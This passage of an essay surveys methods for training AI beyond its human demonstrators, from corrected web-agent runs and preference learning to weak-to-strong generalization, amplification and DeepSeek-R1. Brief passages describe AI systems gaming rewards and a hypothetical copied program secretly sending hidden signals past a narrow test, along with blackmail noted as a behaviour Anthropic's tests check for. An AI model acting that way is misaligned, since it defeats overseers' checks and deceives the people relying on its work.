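| Cloning the teacher's actions only | 9.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's full responses | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding success | 30.4% |
| Teacher takes over after the first mistake | 25.6% |
| Teacher edits the student's failures | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 itself, for comparison | 70.9% |

Two other small models gained about ten points over cloning. The style of the corrections mattered almost as much as their content. The 4B model completed 33.0% of tasks when the teacher wrote in its own style, and 41.1% when the teacher imitated examples of the student's writing. Ishmam and Marino found that most of the loss on the unedited corrections came from unfamiliar phrasing in the reasoning, and only a few percent from the actions that fixed the mistake. They therefore gave more weight to sentences that made the right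 action more probable, and penalised the student for drifting from its usual phrasing. This agrees with the results on forgetting, where unfamiliar text was also the main source of harm.

The student still completes little more than half as many tasks as its teacher, and on live websites every method stayed below 8%. The result also depends on a strong editor. The 4B model reached 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as editor, but 26.9% with the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, which is below plain cloning.

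A person could in principle do this editing, since it requires only reading and writing. They would have to find the first wrong click in a long failed run, know what the right click was, and rewrite the notes and reasoning at every later step in the style of a small language model.

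## Behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, 2017 to 2026

To correct a web agent's failed run, a person has to know which click was right. For some tasks, nobody can supply the right action, though almost anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the example of a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's actions are the forces at its joints from moment to moment. People know what a backflip looks like, but not which forces would make Hopper land one.

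### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Hopper began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips of Hopper, each clip one or two seconds long, and either chose the better one or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. A reward model learnt to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained Hopper to earn the predicted reward. The next clips came from the improved Hopper. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and flip again.

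The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the flips by watching them, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how reliably. They also found that the comparisons had to continue during training. In the video game Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. As with demonstrations in DAgger, the person's judgements need to cover what the learner does now.

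Someone could demonstrate the movement of a backflip, even if nobody could supply the forces, much as Minecraft videos show the game but not the key presses. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a backflip from one video plus human feedback. It also tested a hand-written reward for backflips, taken from Christiano and colleagues. Comparisons were therefore a convenient way to specify the flip, but not the only one.

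### When a copy plays better than its teachers

The backflip suggests a general argument against imitation, that a copy can never be better than whoever it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this limit, then found a way for a copy to exceed it.

Suppose three chess players each know the right move in a different third of positions, and otherwise pick at random from ten legal moves. Each is right 40% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10). A model that learns to copy an equal mixture of their moves perfectly is also right 40% of the time, because in every position it gives the right move a probability of 0.4 and each of the other nine about 0.067. In general, a perfect copy of a mixture of people does as well as their average, so it can't do better than the best of them.

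But a program that always plays the copy's most probable move is right every time, because the players agree only on good moves. A setting called the temperature allows behaviour in between. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the right move's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and near zero it approaches 1, so lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the players.

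To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a chess site, without giving them the board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its data.

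Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably where a typical player might blunder. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that this isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' moves in common positions were also less varied, so there was less for a vote to correct.

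Voting makes a shared mistake worse. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model at low temperature falls for it every time. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Their result is a stronger form of the clean-up effect in the cloned pilots. WebGPT's answers beat its demonstrators' 56% of the time, but WebGPT also used comparisons to choose among 64 attempts.

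### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A vote needs several teachers with different faults. A model might also outperform a single poor teacher if it already knows more than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the larger model could do with good supervision, they trained another copy on the correct answers. Their measure of success was

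gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
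|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the mood of a text | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on unlabelled text from the task |

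Student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which is surprising because they were trained to imitate them. This is probably because the labels only had to indicate which task to do, and the student could already do much of it. The supervisor's mistakes were also hard to predict, so the student did not learn all of them.

Students did learn some of their supervisors' errors, since their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Longer training could make this worse. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation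 the experiment represents.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student's confidence is justified, but it would presumably make a confidently wrong student harder to correct.

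The researchers point out two ways their test may be too easy. Future models will probably know a great deal about how people think, so human errors may be easier for them to copy than a small model's errors were for these students. The pretraining data also contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, so in that sense the students were recovering abilities that somebody had already demonstrated.

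Later work has mostly clarified the limits. *EnsemW2S* (2024) improved the supervisor by combining several weak models' predictions at each token, which also improved the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warned against training too long on weak labels. It also proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student's outputs differ from the supervisor's by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student can also disagree with its supervisor by being less accurate.

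These are mostly single-step tasks. Sriraman and colleagues' 2026 result on experts who slip suggests that longer ones will be harder.

### Copying a person who has help

Another way past the demonstrator's limits is to improve the demonstrator. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano had suggested that an AI could copy a person who has help from another AI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification:

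1. A person receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Training makes the model give that final answer directly, and the loop starts again with the improved model as the helper.

The person working with several copies of the model should do a little better than one copy alone, so the model always has something better to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification. To save the person's time, a second model learns to break up questions and combine answers as the person does, and it produces most of the training data.

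One of the experiments amounts to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a table shows where one shuffle moves each of 64 cards, and the question is where the card in position 5 will be after 13 shuffles. The helper is asked where the card will be after six shuffles, and answers 40. It is then asked where a card in position 40 will be after six more, and answers 17. The table shows that the last shuffle moves the card from position 17 to position 22.

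At the start the model is untrained, and only questions about two or three shuffles can be answered from the table alone. Once the model has learnt to answer those, it can help answer questions about up to seven shuffles, and further rounds raise the limit to 15, 31 and then 63. Mistakes can build up. If the answers for three shuffles were right 99% of the time and the model copied every error, accuracy would fall to about 85% by 63 shuffles.

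On five puzzles of this kind, the method learnt almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a short program played the part of the person, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. OpenAI applied the idea to a real task, summarising books, in 2021, but books are easier to divide into parts than most problems are.

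Their example of a harder task is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, then divide usefulness into likely demand, delays and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much delay is worth how much money. They hope the model learns these values from the person while it learns the task.

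### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that capability amplification would work. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* gives his reasons, along with Christiano's replies. He liked the central idea of copying a person, because an exact copy of a decent person would be as safe as that person, which isn't true of a system trained to win the person's approval. His objections concern what happens when many copies work together and when the copies aren't exact.

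A system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. If thousands of people each spend a day passing notes to one another, and nobody understands the overall plan, their good intentions can't steer it. Christiano agreed that this could happen but replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. The aim is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, then combine them in ways that add none.

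It is also unclear whether small pieces of thought can add up to a difficult discovery. Yudkowsky asked how agents who can learn algebra in a day, but live only for that day, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano thought this was a question for experiments. One commenter on the post thought 100,000 scientists with a week each might well match one scientist with a year, but doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could. Ten minutes may be too short to absorb what the others have found.

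The third objection matters most for imitation. Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a program that plays Go just like a particular master is harder than building one that beats that master. An AI that could copy people exactly would therefore already be very powerful, and someone would have to make it safe first. An inexact copy isn't guaranteed to act as the person would. If asked for a program that solves Rubik's cubes, it might write one that also uses the computer's memory to send hidden phone signals. A test that checks only whether the cubes get solved would not reveal this.

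Christiano agreed that exact copying was implausible and did not rely on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer, itself built by amplification, inspect how the model reached its answers, and to use separate methods to prevent rare but disastrous behaviour. He described both as hard problems. Under this plan imitation loses much of its appeal, because the system's safety depends on oversight that nobody had yet built.

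### Rewards from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so training needs neither a demonstration nor a human judge. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used such checks to train a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. They deliberately left out demonstrations, arguing that human examples limit a model to human performance and that written solutions often omit the checking and rethinking behind them.

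The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. Nothing judged the reasoning itself. Training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each correct attempt scores 1 point, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes correct attempts more probable and wrong ones less so.

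If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.16%. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and the smaller base model in Chu and colleagues' experiments did not.

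DeepSeek's base model was good enough to improve from its own attempts. Over about 5.3 million of them, its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though this training included no demonstrations of either.

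The model had probably encountered examples of these habits in pretraining. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can develop such habits without a separate set of demonstrations, but not that a model could acquire them without any earlier exposure to human reasoning.

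### Why DeepSeek put examples back

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was often difficult to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. To build its successor, R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

Most of the demonstrations used to start R1's training came from R1-Zero. The researchers kept attempts with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, another model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The researchers say they did this mainly to make a better product. For example, users preferred reasoning in the first person, and R1 uses "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we". The researchers also warn that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

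R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second round of supervised fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no demonstrations | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| R1 after the first examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
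| After about 800,000 more examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

A few thousand examples greatly improved how well the model followed instructions, but left it 19 points behind R1-Zero in mathematics. Reinforcement learning closed most of that gap. The examples mostly taught the model how to present its work, while checkable rewards improved the work itself. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on some tests, including a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 against 88.1), so making the model's output more readable may have made it less accurate on those tests.

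Supervised fine-tuning also remained a large part of R1's training. About 600,000 of the 800,000 later examples were reasoning that the model had produced, filtered for correct answers. DeepSeek then used R1 to train smaller models. A model had replaced the human demonstrator in subjects where a program could check the work.

### A proof that nobody could demonstrate

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859, and nobody had been able to demonstrate a proof.

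The proof described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

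The proof doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model, or how much the model learnt from human examples of other proofs. Alpöge also guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But the result shows that a person and an AI together can go beyond every existing demonstration, and that others can confirm work they could not have produced.

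### Work that people can neither do nor check

Much important work has no such checker. Nobody can be sure which transit design is better before a city builds one, and Christiano and colleagues note that data on the long-term results would take about ten years to arrive. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code that may be dangerous to run. Even if the code passed its tests, it might also do things the tests don't cover.

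Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes current training as three kinds of teaching. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, comparisons teach taste through a learned judge, and checkable rewards teach judgement through a program. When a program can't check the output, developers are left mostly with the first two.

At DeepSeek, for example, Guo and colleagues used human annotators to create supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward, and limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred steps. They trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. That model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. Repeating the comparison reduces random errors, but not errors that the model makes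 every time.

The researchers used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit it. They name writing as a task where a reliable reward is hard to build. In Burns and colleagues' tests, weak supervision also worked worst for teaching models to judge answers, recovering only about a tenth of the gap.

Written principles are another source of guidance. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments on ethical advice, people wrote the principles and Claude applied them to its own drafts. This worked well on Anthropic's tests of behaviour, where researchers could recognise a bad outcome such as blackmail. Principles help less with the transit system, because a model can follow all of them and still misjudge how many people will take the bus.
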